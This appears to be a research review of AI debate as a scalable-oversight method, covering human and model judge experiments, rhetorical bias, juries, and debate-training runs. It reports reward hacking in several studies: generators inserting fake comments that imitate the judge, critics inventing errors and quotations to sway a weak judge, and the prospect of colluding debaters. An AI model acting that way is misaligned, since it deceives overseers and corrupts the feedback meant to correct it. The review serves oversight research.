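The debate group happened to start ten points behind the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points ahead, but with groups this small, that difference could be due to chance. The changes of mind are better evidence. In the debate group, 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way. In the consultancy group, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one.

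The evidence is weaker for Carro and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit also carries over to related questions. The 58.4% in the last row is not significantly above chance. It is close to the 57.6% for ordinary debate, but the uncertainty on the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could be much smaller on related questions.

Debates of three short turns corrected some of the misinformed judges' false beliefs but left most in place, so Irving and colleagues' worry about judges' prior beliefs was partly justified.

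The experiment may have helped the true side by requiring debaters to argue in line with the general claim as well as the specific one. The team introduced this rule because models tend to be truthful, and the two debaters might otherwise have drifted towards the same position in different words. But it forced the debater on the false side to defend more than it needed to. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States restricted an existing supersonic market in the 1970s. Its defender cited Concorde's commercial flights from 1976, while the opponent had to maintain that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed. A debater that could choose its own false claim would probably pick one that is harder to refute. The team also wrote the statements from sources such as NASA without having experts in these subjects check them.

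The earlier study closest to this one used topics on which people have firmer opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judge factual claims through debate or consultancy. A companion study used model judges, and the claims also covered climate change. Carro and colleagues report that debate outperformed consultancy in that work too, but that the human gains were smaller than in their own experiment. People in the earlier study started with higher accuracy, so they had less room to improve. Stronger prior beliefs may also have limited the gains, but nobody has yet varied the strength of belief while keeping the questions the same.

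### Models that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to model judges chosen to be weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on public benchmarks. The relevant facts were probably in these models' training data. Without special instructions, most models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly before reading the debates. To get judges who started out wrong, the team instructed some models to hold the false general belief, and instructed others to hold the true one.

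| Judge | No assigned belief, before → after | Half assigned each belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. In the middle column, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, although Claude's drop was just short of significant (*p* = 0.068). The five changes in that column average almost exactly zero. Three small open models also did worse after debate, including Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

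The averages near 50% in the right-hand column combine changes in opposite directions. When Claude Sonnet 4 had the true belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4%. When it had the false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, so reading both sides moved it further towards what it had been told to think. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% with the false one, because the judge tended to agree with whoever was arguing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, with debate raising its accuracy under the false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%.

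A model told to hold a belief may not resemble a person who holds one. The judge had instructions to respond authentically from its assigned perspective, and also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that stuck to the false belief may have been following the first instruction. The runs without an assigned belief avoid this problem, but they leave little room for improvement.

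Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. This would reconcile their results with the earlier ones. Human judges didn't know when Concorde had flown, so the debaters' knowledge worked much like a hidden text. Most of the model judges already knew, so they were in the same position as Kenton and colleagues' judges on visible tasks.

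They also consider whether the gap in ability between judge and debaters matters. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model, so debate might help when the gap is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5, and the small open models too far behind. But the human judges were presumably the furthest behind on these subjects and gained the most, so the gap can't be the only factor. The human results fit more easily with Elasky and colleagues' condition that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

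### Rhetoric that moves human judges

A debate can inform its judge and still reward the better performer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how far style alone moves a verdict. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had two models accuse different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. They chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had most often accused. The judges read only the six-turn debate, in which each side set out some facts, made its case, then rebutted the other.

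Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered versions, making 68 in all. In an altered version, one side used one of four techniques in its argument and rebuttal:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to one early fact as the standard for everything that follows.
- **Verbosity:** it adds another supporting reason and explains it at length.
- **Fallacies:** it uses a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
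- **Jargon:** it describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language.

Half of the altered versions helped the side accusing the real culprit and half helped its opponent, so the experiment could separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right. The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the real culprit.

The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a technique and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The average shift is half the difference between these figures.

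The estimated effects of the individual techniques were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, because only about 75 people saw each technique. The effects also didn't differ detectably from one another, so these results aren't grounds for guarding against verbosity in particular.

In the plain debates, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. That share was four points lower when the first speaker used a technique and 21 points lower when the second speaker did. Compared with plain debates, only the second speaker gained from using a technique. The 70.8% figure is uncertain because only 72 people judged the plain debates, but it gives some reason to question the 8.6-point average, which assumes that a technique helps both speakers equally.

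Liu and colleagues first tried each altered debate on six model judges and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed the other way. They rewrote the debates that failed until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric already selected to sway models, and ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for rhetoric that sways the judge, with far more attempts and with the actual judge, so the estimate could be too low for such a model.

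The more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the rhetoric. The team altered one side's turns but left the other side's as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent could not do its job of pointing out that an argument was circular or that a forensic term added nothing. The experiment shows that these techniques work on people when they go unchallenged.

Some evidence suggests that a challenge would have helped. The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who judged an altered debate. However, they were no better at finding the culprit, and disbelieving a side may have made it easier to call that side biased. Without help, people could barely tell altered debates from plain ones. They reported biased argument in 55% of altered debates and 49% of plain ones. Experience with debating or detective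 stories did not reliably protect them.

### Why both results can hold

Carro and colleagues measured whether people moved towards the truth after reading a debate. Liu and colleagues measured whether people moved towards whichever side had been altered, which was wrong half the time. A judge can do both. Suppose judges are 57.6% accurate after a debate, and a rhetorical technique moves them 8.6 points towards the side that uses it. Average accuracy stays at 57.6% if both sides are equally likely to use the technique, but falls to 49% if only the liar does. The 57.6% and 8.6-point figures come from different tasks and shouldn't really be combined, but they show the scale of the problem, since a one-sided shift of this size would cancel about half of the gain from debate.

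In debate, liars might have more use for rhetoric than honest debaters do, because an honest debater can win on the evidence and a liar needs something else. But training on a judge's verdicts would reward both debaters for whatever persuades that judge, and if both learned the same techniques equally well, the effects could cancel out. Neither experiment addresses whether liars would benefit more, because in both, people assigned the debaters' positions in advance.

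The detective study also doesn't confirm a second time that debate helps people. Judges of the plain debates named the culprit about 51% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The team didn't measure how people would have done without a debate, and it made the stories hard by picking the most suspicious innocent suspect as the wrong answer, so debate may have helped a little or not at all. Both debaters also worked from the same small set of facts and could not add new ones. If debate helps mainly by supplying information, it should help least on this kind of task.

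### Juries

Human judges can make systematic errors, for example when most people are swayed by the same rhetoric or share a false belief. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats such errors as a weak point of debate. It looks for partial remedies in the structure of the protocol, such as when to consult a human and how to train the judges. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) are more worried in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. As Carro and colleagues report their argument, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and what matters is how judges perform on the worst claims that a debater can steer towards. When a debate narrows to one small claim, a dishonest debater needs only one claim within reach that judges reliably get wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose using a jury of judges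 who differ from one another.

Some standard arithmetic shows why the jurors have to differ. If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each judge is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35.2% and 29%. Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the judges already have, so on a claim that fools most of them, a larger jury of the same kind of judge is less accurate than one judge picked at random.

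Carro and colleagues simulated juries by grouping people who had judged the same debate individually. They formed the 72 groups of three afterward, so the members never deliberated together. Majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest final accuracy in the human experiments.

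That 19-point rise is the effect of debate on the groups, and most of it would have occurred without voting. After debate, individual judges in the three experiments that supplied the groups were right about 59% of the time. The formula predicts about 63% for a majority of three such judges, close to the observed 62.5%. Voting therefore added perhaps four points, and weighting by confidence another three. With only 72 groups, neither improvement is distinguishable from zero.

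The groups also did worse when most members shared a false belief at the start, as expected from the arithmetic. After the debate, the majority was right 41.7% of the time in groups where two or three members had begun misinformed, compared with 83.3% in groups where most had begun with the true belief.

In a separate experiment, people did not judge debates more accurately after discussing them with each other. Groups of two to four discussed a debate online for 3 to 10 minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, each person talked with two models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

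Discussion did more harm among copies of one model. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a judge in the majority. Judges with the right answer gave in more often than judges with the wrong one (25.8% against 17.7%). Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive, but the difference was not significant after they accounted for the judges' confidence. Models told to hold a false belief may also just be less likely to give it up. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied four biases in model judges, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to follow the crowd, and found that having the judges debate each other sharply amplified them.

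Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. This is the best evidence so far that diversity helps, as Voudouris and colleagues had argued. But the mixed panels' instructions also gave the judges different invented backgrounds, such as religion and political affiliation, so either difference could explain the result. The team didn't test voting in mixed panels. The debaters argued statements the team had assigned, so no panel has yet faced an opponent that searches for the claim the panel is most likely to get wrong.

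### Rounds, speaking order, jury size and voting rule

Debates with three turns per side helped the people in Carro and colleagues' study, while the 2022 debates with one or two turns didn't, but the experiments differed in so many other ways that this only suggests that length matters. For model judges, the value of another turn seems to depend on how weak the judge is. Rebuttals didn't help the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that with one more rebuttal, a weakened judge was nearly as accurate as a standard judge with a shorter debate. Longer debates also take more of human judges' time and attention, so it makes sense to start with short debates and add a round only if it improves verdicts on questions with known answers.

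Speaking order is easier to control for. In the detective study, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference could be entirely due to the stories, because each story kept the same speaking order in every version. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the two easiest stories, where people were 72% and 66% accurate, and second in the two hardest, where they were 51% and 29% accurate. Liu and colleagues nonetheless treat the difference as a strong advantage for the first speaker. Carro and colleagues, citing their own earlier work, say that sequential debates can favour the second speaker. They had both debaters write each turn at the same time and produced every debate in both orders, which takes little effort and removes the need to know which speaker has the advantage.

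For jury size, three judges are a reasonable default, and the money for a fourth is probably better spent on a different kind of judge. Going from three model judges to seven brought Carro and colleagues no reliable improvement under any voting rule. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that judge whether answers are correct, found much the same without any debate. The best of ten possible three-judge panels scored 89.61%, and its best single judge scored 89.55% at a third of the cost. The paper explains this with a formula for *K* judges who each have error rate ε and whose errors have an average correlation ρ:

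variance of the panel's error = (1/*K*) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ].

If each judge is wrong 30% of the time, a single judge's error has a variance of 0.21. Averaging three judges with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.07, and averaging seven reduces it to 0.03. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, three judges reduce it only to 0.18 and seven to 0.17, so the last four add almost nothing. Good model judges tend to make the same mistakes, often in the same direction. In 14 of the 20 settings that Elasky and colleagues examined, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting wrong answers.

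The judges should vote separately rather than having to reach a consensus. When Carro and colleagues required panels of identical model judges to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels in which most judges had been given the true belief. The accuracy of these panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9% as the majority tried to persuade the remaining judge.

Whether to weight votes by confidence is less clear, because the two human studies had conflicting results. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges were right in 61.3% of all verdicts and in 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, though only 28% of verdicts were that confident. In the detective study, people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident people were slightly more likely to have chosen the side using a rhetorical technique.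 If that pattern holds for a developer's own judges, weighting by confidence would give more influence to people swayed by rhetoric. The developer could check which pattern applies with a few hundred verdicts on questions with known answers, and until then a simple majority vote is safer.

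## Training models by debate

The debaters in the last section were not trained to win debates. When two opposing models are rewarded for winning, each learns what persuades their particular judge. Only a training run can show whether the judge's verdicts still track the truth when both debaters have learned this, and the first detailed runs with capable models date from 2026.

### The training loop

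The fullest account is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (August 2026). RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge's verdicts supply the reward. The game is simpler than the one Irving and colleagues proposed, because only one debater answers the question. A single policy plays both parts under different prompts. As Alice, the generator, it writes solutions, and as Bob, the critic, it attacks them. Each round has five steps:

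1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution for the others to read.
2. Bob reads the question and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, a weaker model that stays frozen throughout training, reads the question, the solution and the critique. It votes eight times, independently, on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's reward is 1 − *r*. If she wins six votes of eight, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
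5. Reinforcement learning makes the better-rewarded texts more likely, for both roles.

Averaging eight votes makes the reward less noisy. If a judge would accept a solution half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single vote and 0.18 for the average of eight. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, which is the kind a policy learns to exploit.

To work out which text was responsible for the outcome, the team picked one turn at random in each debate, had the policy write several versions of it, and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. If the turn was Bob's, all the versions criticised the same solution, so the team could compare the critiques directly. Because each debate had two turns, about half of each batch trained Alice and half trained Bob.

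As in the original proposal, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training. The blog version of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as he can whether or not the client is guilty. The team counts the game as working if Alice's solutions are correct, even if Bob lies. Irving and colleagues had hoped that honesty would be the best strategy for both debaters. Here the judge has to recognise Bob's false objections, and much of what follows depends on how well it does so.

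### The result on competition mathematics

The policy in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The team had the correct answers but did not use them in the debate reward. The judge alone solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

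The baseline used the same training, but the judge read only Alice's solution. A third run rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising even after accuracy peaked and began to fall. The judge's MCC, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, fell steadily. With debate, MCC held up for much longer and accuracy plateaued.

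| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Holds |
| True answers | 77.3% | Holds |

Debate therefore recovered a little under half of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling:

gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

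That percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from only one run, the baseline from three and debate from four. If the ceiling were one point higher, the share would fall to 37%, and if it were one point lower, the share would rise to 57%. The paper estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warns that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

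The plateau matters more than the two points. Comparing peaks favors the baseline because it takes each run at its best moment, which can't be found without an answer key. A developer who had an answer key would train on it instead of using the judge. A developer without one would probably train past the baseline's peak without knowing it.

Some of the plateau's length may reflect slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. She therefore had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. But slower training can't easily explain the higher peak or the different habits Alice picked up. Accuracy had also levelled off by about 40% of the way through and didn't collapse in the remaining steps.

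The judge was also not much weaker than the debaters, since it could solve two thirds of the problems itself and the best debate-trained policy was only eight points better. But the judge's task was harder in one respect than it is in the theory, because it had to rule on Alice's final answer rather than her reasoning. If Bob points to a real error in the middle of a solution, the answer may still be right, and the judge then has to work it out for itself. In a game about whether each step is valid, a single exposed flaw would decide the debate.

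### What the two sides learned

When trained without an opponent, Alice learned to sound authoritative, rely on unproved shortcuts, declare problems faulty and insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, the DeepMind team found these fake comments in about 90% of her solutions, and by 60% in nearly all of them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated Alice's steps.

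With an opponent, Alice mostly dropped these habits, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty. Bob learned two main attacks. He pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. He also quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, but this won him only a vote or two and seldom a majority.

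Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was correct. Later he rarely did, even though his prompt in most runs told him to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. A different prompt, asking for the strongest case against Alice, eventually led to the same behaviour. Bob was rewarded only when Alice lost, and this reward outweighed the instruction.

The runs also suggest why models learn so easily to fool a judge. When the team trained on true answers, reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller with a model judge, and training on a fifth of the data sharpened this contrast between the two setups. The team thinks this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that policies carry consistent blind spots over to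 new questions. A few exploitable training problems could therefore lead a model to exploit the judge on many others.

### Why the critic needs a word limit

In the team's first attempts, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew longer, and because the judge tended to believe long critiques, Bob was soon winning on almost every problem. The blog version of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that accuracy then collapsed.

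Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes and can fit his attack to it, while her solution has to survive any attack he might come up with. Some advantage is useful because it forces Alice to write solutions that hold up under attack. But if Bob wins regardless of what she writes, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, and Alice has nothing to learn from. *J* (the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate) is then close to zero. It is less clear why accuracy collapsed instead of stalling. One possibility is that Alice and Bob share their weights, so training that makes Bob more aggressive also changes the model that writes the solutions.

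The remedy was to limit the length of Bob's visible critique, but not his private reasoning, with a penalty that grew with each excess word. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked and gave similar accuracy. At 150 words Bob became more emphatic and sometimes dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable. The DeepMind team thinks that, with current models, the critic will fool the judge by default unless the rules restrain the players.

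The word limit can keep a critic from explaining an error, though these contest problems may partly hide this drawback. A slip in a contest solution can often be explained in a sentence or two. A subtle error in a long proof, or a misleading omission in a research report, may take a page to explain to someone who doesn't know the subject. With only 150 words, the critic can only assert that the error exists, and the judge must either accept the claim on trust or ignore it. More rounds could spread a long explanation over several turns, but each turn is also another chance to persuade by other means. The limit also has to suit the judge. The team could see that its limits worked because it had the answers. A developer without them would have to set the limit using a similar task with known answers and hope that it also works for the new task.

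Checking a critic's claims, where possible, is another way to restrain it. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a specific requirement that the answer probably violates, and an external validator checks whether it does. The result trains both the generator and the critic, so the critic isn't rewarded for a persuasive false alarm. This removes the main reason to limit length, but only for faults that a validator can test. The method is much better suited to a program that fails on a given input than to an essay with a one-sided argument.

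### A similar experiment in which the judge got worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same game at about the same time, with a Qwen3 model as both players and a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, as it did at DeepMind. But their critic learned to fool the judge with harsh, baseless objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

A policy can improve even while its judge becomes less accurate. In an invented example, 80% of solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. After the critic learns to pressure it into rejecting solutions, the judge accepts only 30% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls from 82% to 43%, but *J*, the difference between the two acceptance rates, falls only from 0.40 to 0.25. As long as *J* stays positive, the generator still gains by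 being right.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the different outcomes mainly to difficulty. Wells and colleagues used MATH, an easier set of problems that their policy could largely solve before training and whose solutions were easy to check. To leave room for improvement, they limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens, which the DeepMind team regards as an artificial handicap. The DeepMind runs used harder problems, stronger models and training that updated all of the policy's parameters, and both Alice and Bob still had real skills to learn. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so its main way to earn reward is to invent them.

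This is plausible, but the word limit may explain as much of the difference. Without a limit, the DeepMind critic also overwhelmed the judge on the harder problems and with the stronger models. Wells and colleagues let the critic write several times DeepMind's 150 words, and in the longer version of their game it also had the last word. If the limit is the explanation, the two experiments agree about critics that have room to write at length. Running the DeepMind game on easy problems, or the other game with a tight limit, would separate the two explanations, but nobody has yet done either. The evidence from Wells and colleagues is also weaker, because the published curves come from a single random seed.

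### A weaker judge and one more rebuttal

Since the standard judge could solve most of the problems, the DeepMind team also tried a judge that probably couldn't. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words. They compared three games: Alice alone, Alice followed by Bob, and Alice followed by Bob and then a rebuttal from Alice.

Alice alone quickly hacked this judge. Adding Bob slowed the decline in MCC, and adding the rebuttal slowed it further. Each addition also brought a matching gain in Alice's accuracy on held-out problems. With the rebuttal, the policy became nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal didn't help the standard judge, much as Elasky and colleagues had found for judges reading debates between untrained models.

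The judge's MCC started lower in the rebuttal game than in the standard game but fell at about the same rate. The team infers that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more to the final policy than how good it was at first, although a judge that starts out poor does slow learning.

Bob faced a judge that could check little of what he said, and he mostly bluffed, including by making up quotations from Alice's solution. His valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. Alice answered with emphasis and accusations, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had her reply. Her extra turn therefore improved the reward without making either debater more honest. An auditor reading those transcripts might well have concluded that the run was failing.

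### Debaters told to mislead

A policy might also try to mislead the judge from the start. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests a mild form of this by prompting Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. In some runs, it also prompts Bob to argue for whichever verdict is false.

Alice at first followed the instruction to mislead, so accuracy started far lower, and she sometimes revealed the plan in her solution. Training gradually weakened the instruction's effect, and accuracy rose to about the same peak as under the normal prompts. With the standard judge, debate again kept the judge more reliable than the baseline did. With the weakened judge, Alice reached roughly the usual peak even when both players had been told to mislead, although the judge performed worse. Training did not stop Bob from inventing errors, and the judge continued to believe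 him.

The team's explanation is that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. If so, the result depends on Alice being able to solve the problem. On problems she can't solve, where people most want a safeguard, arguing persuasively for a wrong answer could be the easier way to win.

Prompting a model to underperform also induces only a weak kind of misalignment. In a related self-play experiment, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that accuracy recovered more slowly on topics where the debaters were instructed to underperform, and more slowly still in longer debates. Debate also assumes that both players are trying to win. Two models that protect each other instead could agree on a wrong answer, and the judge would hear no objection. The DeepMind team's post therefore presents debate as training for models that aren't yet misaligned enough to collude, and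 doesn't claim that it would restrain models that already are.

### What the opponent contributes

Adding an opponent makes training more expensive and less stable, so the DeepMind team looked for simpler ways to protect the judge. They tried showing it two solutions and asking which was better, because a correct solution might expose the errors in a wrong one. Alice learned to hack this comparison faster than the baseline, since the judge often chose on grounds other than correctness. The team also tried asking Alice to write her solution in short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics. This changed only the layout, and the judge still gave a single verdict on the whole solution, so the result is only weak evidence about rewarding steps separately.

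In preliminary runs, debate did no better than the baseline when the critic didn't train alongside Alice, or when draws were allowed. The team concludes that training Alice and the critic together is essential.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) describe the first successful attempt to train debaters for oversight. They had copies of Llama-3-8B argue assigned answers to QuALITY reading questions before a judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, that could not see the story. They sampled pairs of speeches and trained the model to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in its side. The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before training. Debate training also raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the judge without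 an opponent produced no similar gain.

The extra accuracy seems to have come from better evidence, not from rebuttal. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read a separate case for each side, and 77% with debate. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. Quotations help a judge who can't see the text, so the four-point gain is weak evidence about tasks like DeepMind's, where the judge can see the material.

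*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research group Arcadia Alignment, tested more directly whether the critic needs training. The team used best-of-*N* selection as a low-compute stand-in for a training run. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the results. The team then calculated which solution would win if Alice submitted the best of *n* attempts, each scored against the most damaging of *m* critiques.

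This takes no further sampling. In a pool of *N* solutions ranked from worst to best, the chance that best-of-*n* picks the one in place *k* is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of selection when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The team could vary the pressure on Alice and Bob separately, since raising *n* puts more on Alice and raising *m* puts more on Bob. The debaters' texts still cost about $500 per question.

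Selecting solutions only for the judge's approval exploited the judge on programming problems, raising Alice's win rate while lowering her accuracy, but it raised accuracy on ARC puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy on programming and also helped on formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on proofs. Giving Alice more room to think, to match the length of the debate, did not explain the gains on programming or puzzles, but it worked better than debate on proofs.

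Overall, choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference to accuracy. A comment on the post offers a partial explanation: sampling many critiques and averaging the judge's scores helped a lot, and picking the harshest one added little in most settings. A developer could use this averaging method without training a critic.

The programming transcripts show that a stronger critique can lead the judge to the right verdict through a wrong calculation. One program had to compute the expected number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. On a star with two arms of length one, it gave 6, but the true value is 5. In a weak critique, the critic tried this input, miscalculated the answer as 6 and missed the error. In the strongest critique, the critic tried the same input, miscalculated the answer as 4 and declared the program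 broken. The judge then correctly rejected the program with near certainty, and Arcadia Alignment counted the critique as a successful counterexample. Rewarding such critiques teaches a critic to look for inputs that break programs, which is useful, but it doesn't require the critic's arithmetic to be right.

DeepMind found that an untrained critic didn't help, while Arcadia found that one was enough. The results probably differ because Arcadia's best-of-10 selection is far gentler than DeepMind's long training run. Selection only chooses among texts the model already writes, whereas a model in training can discover a tactic on one question and learn to use it on all the others, and a critic that never changes gives Alice a fixed target. Arcadia's experiment was also small, with 28 questions in the main set, and its debaters had reasoning switched off. The team says its method would miss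 small gains from a better critic. A prompted critic may be enough for a short or light training run, but a longer run probably needs one that keeps learning.

Better critics may not help much if the judge doesn't respond to them. The DeepMind team froze Alice and trained Bob using the true answers. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right decision. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have stuck to its initial verdict. Bob's difficulty in persuading the judge may be one reason debate levelled off below the ceiling.

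### Signs to watch for during a run

A developer should keep a few hundred tasks with known answers out of training and regularly score the judge on them, because a rising reward can't show that a run is going well, even on problems outside the training set.

| What to track | Sign of trouble | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's MCC on tasks with known answers | It falls while reward rises | The known tasks may be easier than the real ones |
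| False positives | They rise, so Alice is fooling the judge | Mislabelled answers look the same |
| False negatives | They rise, so Bob is fooling the judge | Alice may still be improving |
| Bob's win rate | It approaches 100% | Alice also loses often when she is simply wrong |
| Length of critiques | They press against the limit | Some real errors need the space |
| Length of the judge's evaluations | They shrink and echo one player | With the weakened judge they shrank in every game |
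| Text that addresses or imitates the judge | It spreads across unrelated tasks | A search for known tricks misses new ones |

False positives and false negatives need different fixes. If Alice wins with wrong answers, the judge needs a better critic, another rebuttal or more capacity to check. If Bob defeats right answers, a tighter limit or a reply from Alice is more likely to help, and a stronger critic would make the problem worse. The slope of MCC matters at least as much as its level, given what happened with the weakened judge.

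The win rate between Alice and Bob can stay steady while both are still changing at the same speed. The DeepMind team checked for this by pitting each saved version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, and vice versa. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. This test needs no answer key, so it works on any task. It shows when the players have stopped getting better at winning, which is a reasonable point to stop and inspect the policy, but it can't show whether they were winning by telling the truth.

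For tasks without an answer key, the team's post suggests using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. But in the experiment at Meta and Yale, the policies fooled that kind of judge too, which the researchers discovered by reading the outputs. Researchers should also read outputs at intervals during a debate run, starting with the solutions that won all eight votes.

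## Rewarding the steps instead of the result

A judge who reads a critique or a debate still gives one verdict on the whole answer. Under process supervision, the judge gives a verdict on each step of the work. It takes more than a change of layout: in DeepMind's failed test of numbered steps, the judge went on rating the solution as a whole. For mathematics, the procedure usually has four parts:

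1. Split each solution into steps, for example at every line break.
2. Find the first step with a serious mistake. Label the steps before it correct, and label that step and everything after it incorrect.
3. Train a second model, the process reward model or step scorer, to predict these labels. It reads the problem and the solution so far, and scores the latest step.
4. Use the scores to choose among finished solutions, or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

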